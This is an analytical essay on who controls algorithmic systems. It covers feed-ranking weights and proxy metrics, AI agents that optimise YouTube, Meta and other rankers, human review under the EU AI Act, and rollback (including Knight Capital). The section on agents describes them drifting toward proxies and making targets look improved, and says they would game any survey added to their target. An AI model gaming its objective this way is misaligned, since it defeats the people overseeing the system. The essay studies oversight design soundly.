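The Commission didn't need the ranking code to reach its view. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents other researchers from checking the work.

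TikTok rejects the findings. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) quotes the company as calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying they distort how its platform works and its commitment to safety. The company can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of annual global turnover. The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly.

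Even a final decision against TikTok would not prove that its engineers could not predict these effects. They may have known more than the risk assessment shows, or they may never have looked for them. Either way, a firm that says its safeguards work should be able to show how much they change what people see, which removal figures don't measure.

### What engineers and owners can predict

Engineers at a large platform can predict very well how a small change will affect common, recorded outcomes over the next few weeks. They do this by trying the change on real people first, and those people suffer the consequences when it goes wrong. Their tests are much weaker at predicting rare harms, slow changes in belief and shifts in what authors write. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, even if AI agents ran them.

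Owners depend on their engineers for the results, but they can decide how long tests last, how large a holdout group to keep and whether to pay for surveys. They can therefore have much of the missing evidence collected, but they can't run a test on 320 million users if their system has fewer.

An owner can check her firm's predictions by taking ten changes from last year and asking the engineers for three figures on each: the effect measured in the test, the smallest rise in a serious harm the test could have detected, and the effect measured with a holdout six months later. If the test and holdout results mostly agree, she has good reason to trust the next prediction about the same kind of outcome. If nobody can tell her how small a rise in harm the tests could have detected, she doesn't know whether the changes were safe.

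## Checking who chooses the objective

On one view, owners keep control of an automated system by choosing what it maximises. An owner who decides which measure her firm's experiments have to improve can reasonably say that she steers the feed, even if she can't read its code. Engineers suggest changes, and the firm keeps those that improve her measure in tests.

To check this for a particular owner, we can ask what she wants from the feed and which measure stands for it. We then need to find out whether changes she orders to that measure take effect in the live ranking, and whether what she wants improves when the measure does. Many owners can change the ranking without getting the result they wanted.

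### How weights decide between two posts

The most direct way to choose a feed's objective is to set the weights on predicted reactions. Suppose the model gives two posts these chances:

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If every reaction has a weight of 1, post A ranks higher:

Post A: 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.115

Post B: 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08

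If a like counts as 1, a comment as 15 and a reshare as 30, post B ranks higher:

Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.40

Post B: 1 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.79

The model's predictions are the same in both cases. Someone changed two weights, and post B went from scoring lower than post A to scoring almost twice as high. A much smaller change would have put post B ahead. With the weights on likes and reshares still at 1, post B overtakes post A once the weight on comments passes 2.75.

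A large weight doesn't necessarily have a large influence. If likes have a weight of 1 and reshares have a weight of 30, a typical post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare gets 0.05 points from likes and only 0.03 from reshares. Someone who sets the weights without looking at the predictions can't tell how much each reaction will matter.

The weight on a manager's screen may also differ from the one the system actually uses. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff at the Chinese company Tencent run recommender systems. By comparing final scores with the model's raw predictions, the agent worked out that one item's effective weight was 67 times lower than the configured weight that operators saw. An owner who tells staff to change a weight should therefore ask how the ranking of real posts changed, because she can't learn that from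 the settings alone.

### Facebook's change in 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive and controlling shareholder, announced a new objective for the News Feed. It would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over videos and articles that people scrolled past. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like earned one point and a "significant" comment earned 30.

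Zuckerberg changed the Facebook feed worldwide even though he expected people to spend less time on the site, and he said so in advance. This is strong evidence that an owner can choose an objective. He also had commercial reasons for the change. The documents show that staff were worried because people were posting and commenting less.

The results differed from what he had announced. An angry comment could earn as many points as a friendly one, so a post that started a fight could outrank a holiday photo. The Polish party that switched to mostly negative posts was responding to this ranking. Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

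In 2020, employees proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its model expected people to reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but an internal memo quoted in the *Journal* said Zuckerberg did not want to go further if it would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions, meaning the points. Facebook had adopted this measure to make people better off, but protecting it had become a reason to reject a change that might have helped them.

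Changing the weights could still do a lot of good when someone was willing to do it. From 2017 Facebook gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, and in 2020 it cut that weight to zero. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that after the cut people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

### Measures that rise when the service gets worse

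Comments were a proxy, which is a measure that stands for something harder to record. A proxy can rise while the thing it stands for falls. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a test on Bing that gave people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the poor results led them to click on more advertisements. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the broken version looked like a success by their own goals.

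To find a better measure, the Bing team split the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users per month × visits per user × queries per visit

A test can't show whether a change attracts more users, because the engineers decide how many people are in each group. Queries per visit are ambiguous, because a person who searches once may have found the answer or given up. That leaves visits per user, Bing's most important measure, which tends to rise when people are satisfied.

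Suppose each person visits Bing 10 times a month and makes 2 queries per visit, or 20 in total. If a bug worsens the results and raises queries per visit to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the bad results later cut visits to 8, the total falls to 17.6. A short test would show a 10% gain and miss the eventual 12% loss.

Linden (2012) recalls a similar mistake at Amazon, where pop-up advertisements won their tests and stayed up for months. Staff eventually showed that the pop-ups were hurting customers' long-term happiness and Amazon's revenue, and took them down. Amazon had a strong reason to correct this mistake because it was losing money, but a firm has less reason to look for a harm that never reduces its revenue.

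Proxies can also penalise improvements. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) gives the example of counting a search as a success if the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. A search for the time in Rome counts as a failure if the user reads the answer at the top of the page and doesn't click on anything. A team told to raise this measure would have a reason to remove the answer.

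Bing found a good way to check a proxy measure. Its staff collected past experiments, and a panel used user studies, feedback and the existing measures to judge whether each change had been good or bad for users. Analysts could then see how often a proposed measure agreed with the panel. The owner of a feed could do the same with 40 past changes. If her measure agreed with the panel on only 22 of them, it would be little better than chance. But the method is slow and expensive, and a panel of the firm's own experts may overlook the same harms that its measures don't capture.

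### What people click on and what they say they want

Most feeds treat a reader's behaviour as evidence of what she wants. Economists call the preference inferred from her behaviour her revealed preference, and what she says she wants her stated preference. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the posts and asked the user, for each one, whether she wanted to see posts like it.

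Overall, people liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. The ranked posts also expressed more anger and more hostility to the other party. Twitter had found in its own tests that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking was succeeding by the firm's measure while giving people political posts they said they didn't want.

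Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by stated preference instead, using the ten posts each person rated highest out of about 20. These posts were less angry and less hostile than the ones Twitter had chosen, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The researchers then broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of those without hostility to the other party. This greatly reduced the amount of hostile content without giving people more posts from their own side. But the rule came from the researchers' view of what is good for politics, and readers hadn't asked for it. Someone always has to decide whose judgement the measure follows. The simulation had very few posts to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so a platform with thousands of candidates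 might get better results.

A firm can use more than one kind of preference. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young American adults to design news feeds for imagined people. It presents ranking by stated preference as a promising complement to engagement ranking. A firm could also aim for something other than each reader's preferences. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, lists five alternative rankings that researchers tried on users of Facebook, X and Reddit, including one that favours posts that people in both parties endorse.

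### Conflicting goals and the cost of changing them

An owner usually wants several things. If she combines time spent and complaints into one score, she has to decide how many minutes a complaint is worth. At 100 minutes per complaint, a change that adds 101 minutes and one complaint counts as an improvement. She could instead forbid any rise in complaints, but then a change that helped almost everyone might be rejected because a few more people complained. The owner has chosen an objective only if she has made this trade-off herself or knows who made it for her.

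Revenue limits what she can choose. According to *Bonsai* (2025), Meta's 2020 experiments with partly chronological feeds cut time spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. A firm that sells advertising would find that hard to accept. Reddit, once known for a fairly simple feed, eventually adopted engagement-based ranking as well.

Competition can make this worse. If readers leave for a rival with a more gripping feed, the owner no longer has any say in what they see. A controlling shareholder can accept lower profits for a while, but an executive whom shareholders can dismiss has less freedom to do so.

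Some better objectives, however, cause little or no loss of user activity. In a 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported that reducing hostile political posts in people's X feeds did not significantly change how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared posts. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that people with the less hostile feed spent a little less time on X and liked fewer posts, but reacted slightly more often to the posts they did see. Facebook apparently lost no activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions.

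An owner who says competition forces her to keep an objective should therefore be able to name an alternative she tested and how much it cost. If she has never tested one, she doesn't know how much choice she has.

### AI agents that improve ranking systems

In 2026 several companies described AI agents that propose, build and test changes to ranking systems, which used to be engineers' work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes how Google does this at YouTube. One agent suggests changes, trains new versions of the ranking model and scores them on recorded data. A second agent picks the most promising versions for live experiments and stops the experiments that go badly.

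On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on a site-wide measure, and 73% on a measure for the part of YouTube the agents were working on. Each gain was small, at most 0.08% on the site-wide measure, but the agents could run around 100 experiments a week, while engineers had managed about ten at most.

People chose the final target. The agents' prompts list YouTube's main measures in order of importance and set limits on others. An agent also wrote lower-level objectives called training rewards, which determine what the ranking model learns to increase. It searched user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and used them to write new rewards. One reward that added a signal for whether a user was actively engaging with content on the site did better than the reward engineers had designed. Wang and colleagues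 write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success".

An agent chose what YouTube's ranking model maximised, though it did so to raise measures that people had chosen. The stated goal was users' long-term satisfaction, but the agent judged possible rewards by further proxies, such as how well the model's predictions matched long watches. A reward could therefore fit a proxy well without making users more satisfied. Engineers supplied the initial research idea and reviewed the results of the live experiments, but Wang and colleagues don't specify who approved each launch.

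Meta's engineers kept more of the decisions. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, used agents to improve the model that ranks the search suggestions people see before they type anything. Engineers gave the agents this target, where a lower number is better:

target = 0.3 × error in predicting clicks + 0.7 × error in predicting later actions

They gave later actions more weight because, in earlier experiments, better predictions of those actions had gone along with better live results. The weights could determine whether the agents kept a change. Suppose a change raises the first error by 0.003 and lowers the second by 0.003. The target falls by 0.0012, which is enough for the agents to keep the change. If the weights were swapped, the target would rise by 0.0012 and the agents would reject it.

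An earlier version of the system used a target based only on clicks. This target gave too much credit for predicting obvious searches by people who already knew where they wanted to go, and improvements measured against it often failed to appear in live use. Engineers diagnosed the problem and replaced the target.

With the new target, the agents completed 1,097 experiments in 31 days and accepted 325 of the changes. Accepting a change meant only keeping it for further work, not launching it. Engineers reviewed the combined model and ran the live test, in which the number of searches rose by 0.23%. The agents had also adjusted the weights that the model used in training, including the one on later actions, but they couldn't change the target by which engineers judged them.

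The new model also made pages appear more slowly. Li and colleagues point out that an agent working only on prediction quality doesn't reveal this kind of trade-off by itself. Their success measure, the number of searches, has another weakness because it also rose when Bing's results were broken. Other measures in Meta's test moved in the right direction, which makes it more likely that people found the suggestions useful, but the changes were inconclusive.

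Agents can also make a target look as if it is improving when it isn't. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) describe this problem at the Chinese games company NetEase in *AutoLR*. If a useless change gets a lucky score and the agents keep it, their next changes build on it. Many such accidents can add up to what looks like steady progress. Engineers at NetEase decide which versions go into live tests, and people approve each full release, so they have a chance to catch the mistake.

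The people in charge might not specify a target. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks. One agent first turns a vague request into an explicit task, so an owner who asks only for a better feed leaves part of the choice of objective to software, even though people review the proposals.

### The most important lever, or the last one left

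Li and colleagues expect engineers to become research directors, who set the objective, work out what is going wrong and decide what to release. If they are right, the choice of objective will have more effect, because it can guide a hundred experiments a week instead of ten and nobody has to persuade a team of engineers to follow it. An owner with a good measure of what she wants could get much more of it.

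The same development also looks like a loss of control. When people build a ranking system by hand, they choose which ideas to try and which signals to use, and at each step someone may notice a problem that the target doesn't cover. If agents make those choices, the target has to include everything people care about. Engineers who no longer make the changes themselves may also get worse at recognising a bad target.

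Small permitted harms can also add up faster. The YouTube prompt includes an example limit that lets one measure rise by no more than 1%. If such a limit applied to each change separately, 20 changes could raise the measure by about 22% (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22) without breaking the limit. A firm can prevent this by comparing every new version with a fixed starting point.

Meta's case supports the optimistic view so far, because engineers compared the target with live results, noticed it was wrong and could replace it. Whoever chooses the objective needs evidence about whether it serves their aim, and that evidence can't come from the target. For example, a platform could ask a sample of readers every month whether they regret the time they spent on the feed, and keep the answers away from the agents. If the target rises for several months while regret also rises, the owner should change the target.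 The owner shouldn't simply add regret to it, because the agents would then look for ways to improve the survey answers and the owner would need another independent check.

### What owners and engineers hold

Owners can choose the measures their firms pursue, which gives them considerable power. Zuckerberg used this power to change what a large share of the world's internet users saw. But choosing a measure gives an owner control over the outcome only to the extent that the outcome changes with the measure, and most owners would struggle to show how closely it does.

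Engineers have more power over the objective than their job titles suggest. An owner may ask for "meaningful" interactions, but someone has to decide whether a comment is worth 5 likes or 15, and that decision can determine which post ranks higher. But engineers usually can't keep a weight that lowers the measure their managers told them to raise. At YouTube, engineers have also handed some of the detailed choices to agents.

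Any owner can usefully ask when she last accepted a worse score on her main measure for the sake of what it was supposed to represent. In 2018, Zuckerberg could have pointed to the time users spent on the site, which he was willing to lose. By 2020, when he put the points first, he would have found the question harder to answer.

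## Checking whether people can correct single decisions

Even a system with a well-chosen objective makes some bad decisions. A bank may be right to minimise missed payments and still refuse a nurse a loan because its records confuse her with someone else. Firms usually deal with such cases by having a person review the system's decisions. To check whether this gives anyone control, we need to know whether the reviewer can change a decision before it does harm, and whether the reviewer's changes improve decisions overall.

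### Gates and switches

People often describe a reviewer as "in the loop" or "on the loop" without explaining the difference. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the difference by cause and effect. A person's role is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without her. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default but she can step in to prevent or change them. The paper compares the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

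A firm can find out which role a reviewer has by checking what happens to refusal letters while she is on holiday. She is a gate if the letters wait for her return and a switch if they go out anyway. A well-known scale of automation treats this difference as one small step among many, but it determines what happens to a case that nobody reads. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves, so the case gets no decision. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto, after which the computer's decision takes effect.

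The answer can also depend on which decision we ask about. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100% fit, with no person involved in the scoring. Suppose a recruiter then decides whom to invite. Invitations need her approval, but if she invites everyone who scores above 70%, the score in effect determines who is invited. Baum and Laux mention a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

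Someone with a corrective role can act at different times. If she watches the system as it runs, she may be able to stop the current decision. If she reads the logs once a week, she can only change later decisions. She can also set limits beforehand, as a driver might adjust the sensitivity of an emergency brake that works too fast for her to override. Baum and Laux count all of these as corrective, but she can correct a particular decision only if she acts before it takes effect.

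Two reviewers with the same role may form their judgements differently. A loan officer who reads the file before seeing the score provides an independent check, but one who reads it to find out why the score is low probably doesn't. A bank can test whether the score influences its officers' judgements by giving the same files to some officers with the score and to others without it.

### Corrections beyond yes or no

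A benefits officer who can only approve or reject has two responses to many kinds of mistake, which is the problem that Ashby's law describes. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sets out six levels of intervention, ordered by how much mental effort they take. Here is how they might apply to benefits claims:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
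|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the decision for now and lets the system decide again later | Holds a refusal until a new payslip arrives |
| 2 | Rejects or changes the decision in this case | Grants the claim |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for this case | Corrects the income figure and reruns the claim |
| 4 | Tries out changes to see their effect on this case | Checks whether the claim would fail with last year's income |
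| 5 | Changes the rules for one type of future case | Extends the deadline for people in a flooded town for a month |
| 6 | Changes several connected cases, allowing for side effects | Pauses a housing decision that affects two other claims |

These interventions are temporary. Herrmann gives the example of truck drivers who switch off their brake assistant because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, and sometimes forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time and then restore it.

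If people keep making the same correction, engineers should change the system permanently. For example, officers might find that the software wrongly flags almost everyone with dual citizenship for fraud. It would be much better to record the corrections and fix the cause than to keep clearing these people one at a time for years.

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them in experiments, so it isn't clear that reviewers with all six options would make fewer mistakes. Each added option also gives a reviewer another way to get a case wrong.

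### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They conclude that an overseer needs causal power, sufficient knowledge ("epistemic access"), self-control and fitting intentions. The first three make her morally responsible for how she handles the risk, but she is effective only if she also wants to reduce it.

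Causal power means that a reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores her corrections. A bank can test this by having her override a few decisions and following each one to the end. It should check that the customer received the money, since a changed entry on her screen is little evidence that the override took effect.

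A reviewer has epistemic access if she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The firm can test this by mixing cases with known errors into her ordinary work and counting how many she catches. It also has to count how many correct decisions she overturns, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

Self-control means a reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues use the term in the sense of guidance control. Their example is overseeing driverless cars, a job that may be too dull for a normal person to concentrate on. A firm can plant errors and compare how many a reviewer catches at different times of day. If she catches 70% in the morning and 30% of equally difficult ones in the late afternoon, she knows how to recognise the errors but can't stay attentive.

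A reviewer's intentions are fitting if she wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the override to reject highly ranked applicants of colour. Ordinary conflicts of interest can also interfere, since a manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct unfair scores if this means inviting people who look weaker. Nobody can observe intentions directly, but a firm can give reviewers matching files under different names and see whether their overrides favour one group. It can also check whether disagreeing with the software takes more work than agreeing, for example because only disagreement requires a written report, which would give reviewers a reason to agree.

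### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists similar abilities. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not the ranking of social media feeds. Sterz and colleagues match the abilities in Article 14 to their own conditions roughly as follows:

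| Condition | What Article 14 says an overseer should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Disregard, override or reverse an output, choose not to use the system, intervene in it or stop it safely |
| Epistemic access | Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias |
| Self-control | Decide to use the powers above, and stay aware of automation bias |
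| Fitting intentions | Nothing directly |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Reviewers who are aware of it may still fail to resist it, especially if they have 30 seconds per case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias but doesn't adequately address design and context as causes.

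Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list doesn't mention a system's inputs. A recruiter might interpret a score of 40% correctly and never learn that the applicant's microphone had failed.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it in a 2026 amendment to the Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The date for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws is 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, doesn't change the wording of Article 14 but lets the Commission limit its application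 to some products if other EU laws protect people at least as well.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can have all the abilities in Article 14 and still make a system's decisions worse. Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers check every decision. They catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the correct decisions:

Errors corrected: 200 × 0.60 = 120

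Errors missed: 200 − 120 = 80

Correct decisions overturned: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

Errors after review: 80 + 490 = 570

Of the reviewers' 610 overrides, 120 correct an error and 490 replace a correct decision with a wrong one, so errors rise from 200 to 570. The reviewers catch most errors and leave 95% of correct decisions alone. But there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so wrongly overriding 5% of the correct decisions adds more errors than the reviewers could remove.

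If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct decisions that they overturn, review reduces errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Review would reduce errors here only if reviewers overturned fewer correct decisions. Even if they caught all 200 errors, overturning 5% of the correct decisions would create 490 new ones. If they still caught 60% of the errors, they would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the correct decisions to bring the total below 200. At 0.5%, they would overturn 49 correct decisions, and the total would fall to 129.

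The agency could also send reviewers fewer cases. Suppose a filter picks out 1,000 decisions that contain 160 of the errors. The same reviewers would correct 96 errors and overturn 42 correct decisions, leaving 146 errors in total. Or the agency could change a decision only if two reviewers agree. If they judge independently, errors would fall to about 150, but two people who have seen the software's answer may well make the same mistake.

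At their current rates, the same reviewers would reduce errors if the software got more than about 7.7% of decisions wrong. An agency might therefore introduce review when it is useful, later improve the software, and not notice that the reviewers now add more errors than they correct.

These figures count all errors equally. If the 120 corrected errors would have left families without food and the 490 new ones are small overpayments, the review may be worthwhile. It prevents as much harm as it causes if each corrected error would have done about four times as much harm as each new one.

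An agency that reports 610 overrides as proof of active oversight has therefore shown very little. It also needs to know how many of the overrides were right. It can check an income figure against a payslip, but there may be no agreed answer about which of two applicants a firm should have hired. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that this makes it hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

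### What studies of reviewers have found

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight can make flawed systems look legitimate. He wanted agencies to show evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence is mixed but think it is too early to give up on oversight.

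Some of the best evidence that people can correct single decisions comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They were making real decisions and didn't know that anyone would study the fault. They had also heard what the caller said, which the score didn't take into account.

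Experiments on hiring are less encouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés in 1,526 usable scenarios. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, four of whom were about equally qualified. For high-status jobs, they favoured White candidates 49% of the time when they had no AI advice. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates of another race. When the AI's bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Participants sometimes followed the advice even when they thought it was poor.

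The participants were recruited online and were not necessarily recruiters. They also had little chance to notice the bias, because each person saw only four cases and the main candidates were equally good, so accepting the AI's choice was never an obvious mistake. Someone who looked at 500 of the AI's recommendations together could easily have spotted the pattern.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used gender and nationality. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but people in that group were just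 as likely to follow their AI as people with the fair AI were. Their AI shifted their choices against women and Italians.

Yet these professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the advice. So they rejected a lot of useful advice and still adopted some of the AI's bias. Similarly, the benefits reviewers in the example above miss errors and overturn correct decisions.

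Review can also reduce bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters' work with and without AI recommendations, using a score that is higher when men and women are treated more fairly. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' picks from those recommendations scored 0.791, and the candidates they found through their own searches scored 0.813. Recruiters scored highest when they searched after looking at the recommendations. These scores don't measure whether the candidates were good at the job.

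Unlike Wilson's participants, the hotline staff had information that the software didn't. Generalising from so few studies is risky, but a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs and its answer has less to contribute, so it is not surprising if she accepts that answer.

### Why this doesn't work for a feed

Suppose 100 million people each open a feed ten times a day and get 35 posts each time. The system makes 35 billion placements a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each placement could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the platform would need about 12 million reviewers, and they would have to finish each check before the reader's screen loaded.

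Reviewers who check single video placements would miss harmful runs of similar videos, even if a platform could hire them, because they don't see the rest of the feed.

Platforms can review posts instead of placements. If a false report of a burst dam is about to appear in two million feeds, a moderator who removes it corrects two million placements at once. This works well for posts that are harmful wherever they appear, and readers' complaints can help moderators choose which posts to check.

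When harm comes from a combination of posts, people have to correct the system's rules. Reviewers could read the whole feeds of 10,000 randomly chosen readers who had agreed to it. If 1% of all feeds contained long runs of videos about self-harm, the reviewers would find about 100 such feeds and could estimate the true share to within about 0.2 percentage points. Engineers could then limit such runs and check whether the next sample contained fewer. But the sample would probably miss a pattern that affected one reader in 100,000, and the sampled readers would already have seen the videos.

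Baum and Laux describe this kind of change as a move from asking whether a decision was acceptable to asking whether the limits on possible decisions are adequate. Temporary changes can also help. After an earthquake, for example, engineers could lower the weight on copied links and have it return to normal automatically after two days. This is a difficult intervention on Herrmann's scale because it might also hide genuine evacuation notices that people were sharing.

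### What owners and engineers hold

In lending, benefits and hiring, reviewers usually make the overrides, but owners and senior managers determine how effective this power is. They choose whether decisions wait for approval, how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour and whether overrides count against her. They may also influence her judgement without meaning to. In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

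Engineers decide what a reviewer sees and what she can change. They can hide the software's answer until she has recorded her own, plant errors to test whether she catches them, and look for software mistakes that reviewers keep correcting. They usually can't tell whether a particular family should have received a benefit, so they depend on reviewers to identify wrong decisions.

The owner of a feed can have engineers remove one post or restore one account within minutes. This may matter a great deal to the person affected, but it is not evidence that anyone can correct the rest of the day's 35 billion placements.

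## Checking whether the system can be reversed or switched off

Correcting decisions one at a time is little use when a whole system goes wrong. Its owner then has to go back to an earlier version or stop the system altogether. Engineers must be able to restore the earlier version (a rollback), and someone must be able to undo what the faulty one has already done. People must also be able to manage without the system while it is off, and whoever can give the order must be willing to give it. A firm can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others, so each needs its own test:

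| What has to work | Test |
|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | Put last month's version back for 1% of users, with today's data, and time how long it takes to run normally |
| Undoing effects | Pick people harmed by a past error and check whether they are now as well off as similar people it didn't affect |
| Running without the system | Rehearse a shutdown in one region for a day, with the fallback running, and record what breaks |
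| Being willing | Ask when someone last stopped a system at a real cost, and how much harm would make the owner do it again |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the parts responsible and don't cause something worse by stopping them. It adds that the fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. For example, if the fallback for a ranking system is a simpler feed that gets its posts from the same database, a corrupted database will break both, and it is much better to discover this in a rehearsal than in an emergency.

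### How delay adds up

Suppose a faulty update makes 1,000 harmful decisions an hour. Engineers take 20 hours to notice, 3 hours to decide what to do and 1 hour to restore the old version:

1,000 × (20 + 3 + 1) = 24,000 harmful decisions

Restoring the old version instantly would prevent only 1,000 of these, while noticing the problem in half the time would prevent 10,000, so a firm with one-click rollback may have sped up the step that mattered least.

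Fast restoration matters more if the harm grows. If the rate starts at 1,000 an hour and doubles every six hours, as it might when a false report spreads, the total after 24 hours is about 130,000. The last hour accounts for about 15,000 of that.

Engineers can also release the update to 5% of users first, so that it makes only 50 harmful decisions an hour. With less data, they may take longer to notice the fault. But even if they needed 200 hours instead of 20, the total would be 50 × 204 = 10,200 harmful decisions, less than half as many as with a full release.

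### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found when it investigated.

Knight had just installed new code, but a technician missed one of the program's eight servers and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying the flag started the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg was designed to stop when a counter showed that it had traded enough shares. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without testing Power Peg again, so the function kept sending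 orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight had the information it needed to notice the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or warn them that Knight had passed it.

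Nobody had told the technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the cause while it went on trading. They then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because orders carrying the flag were still arriving, and without the new code those servers started running Power Peg too. Restoring an old version is safe only if it still works with everything around it. For a feed, this includes the model's settings, the format of its data and the other programs that depend on it.

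People can intervene before they fully understand a problem, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while trading. If disconnecting for a minute would have cost $500,000 in lost business, it was worth doing once staff thought there was more than a 5% chance that the trades were a mistake.

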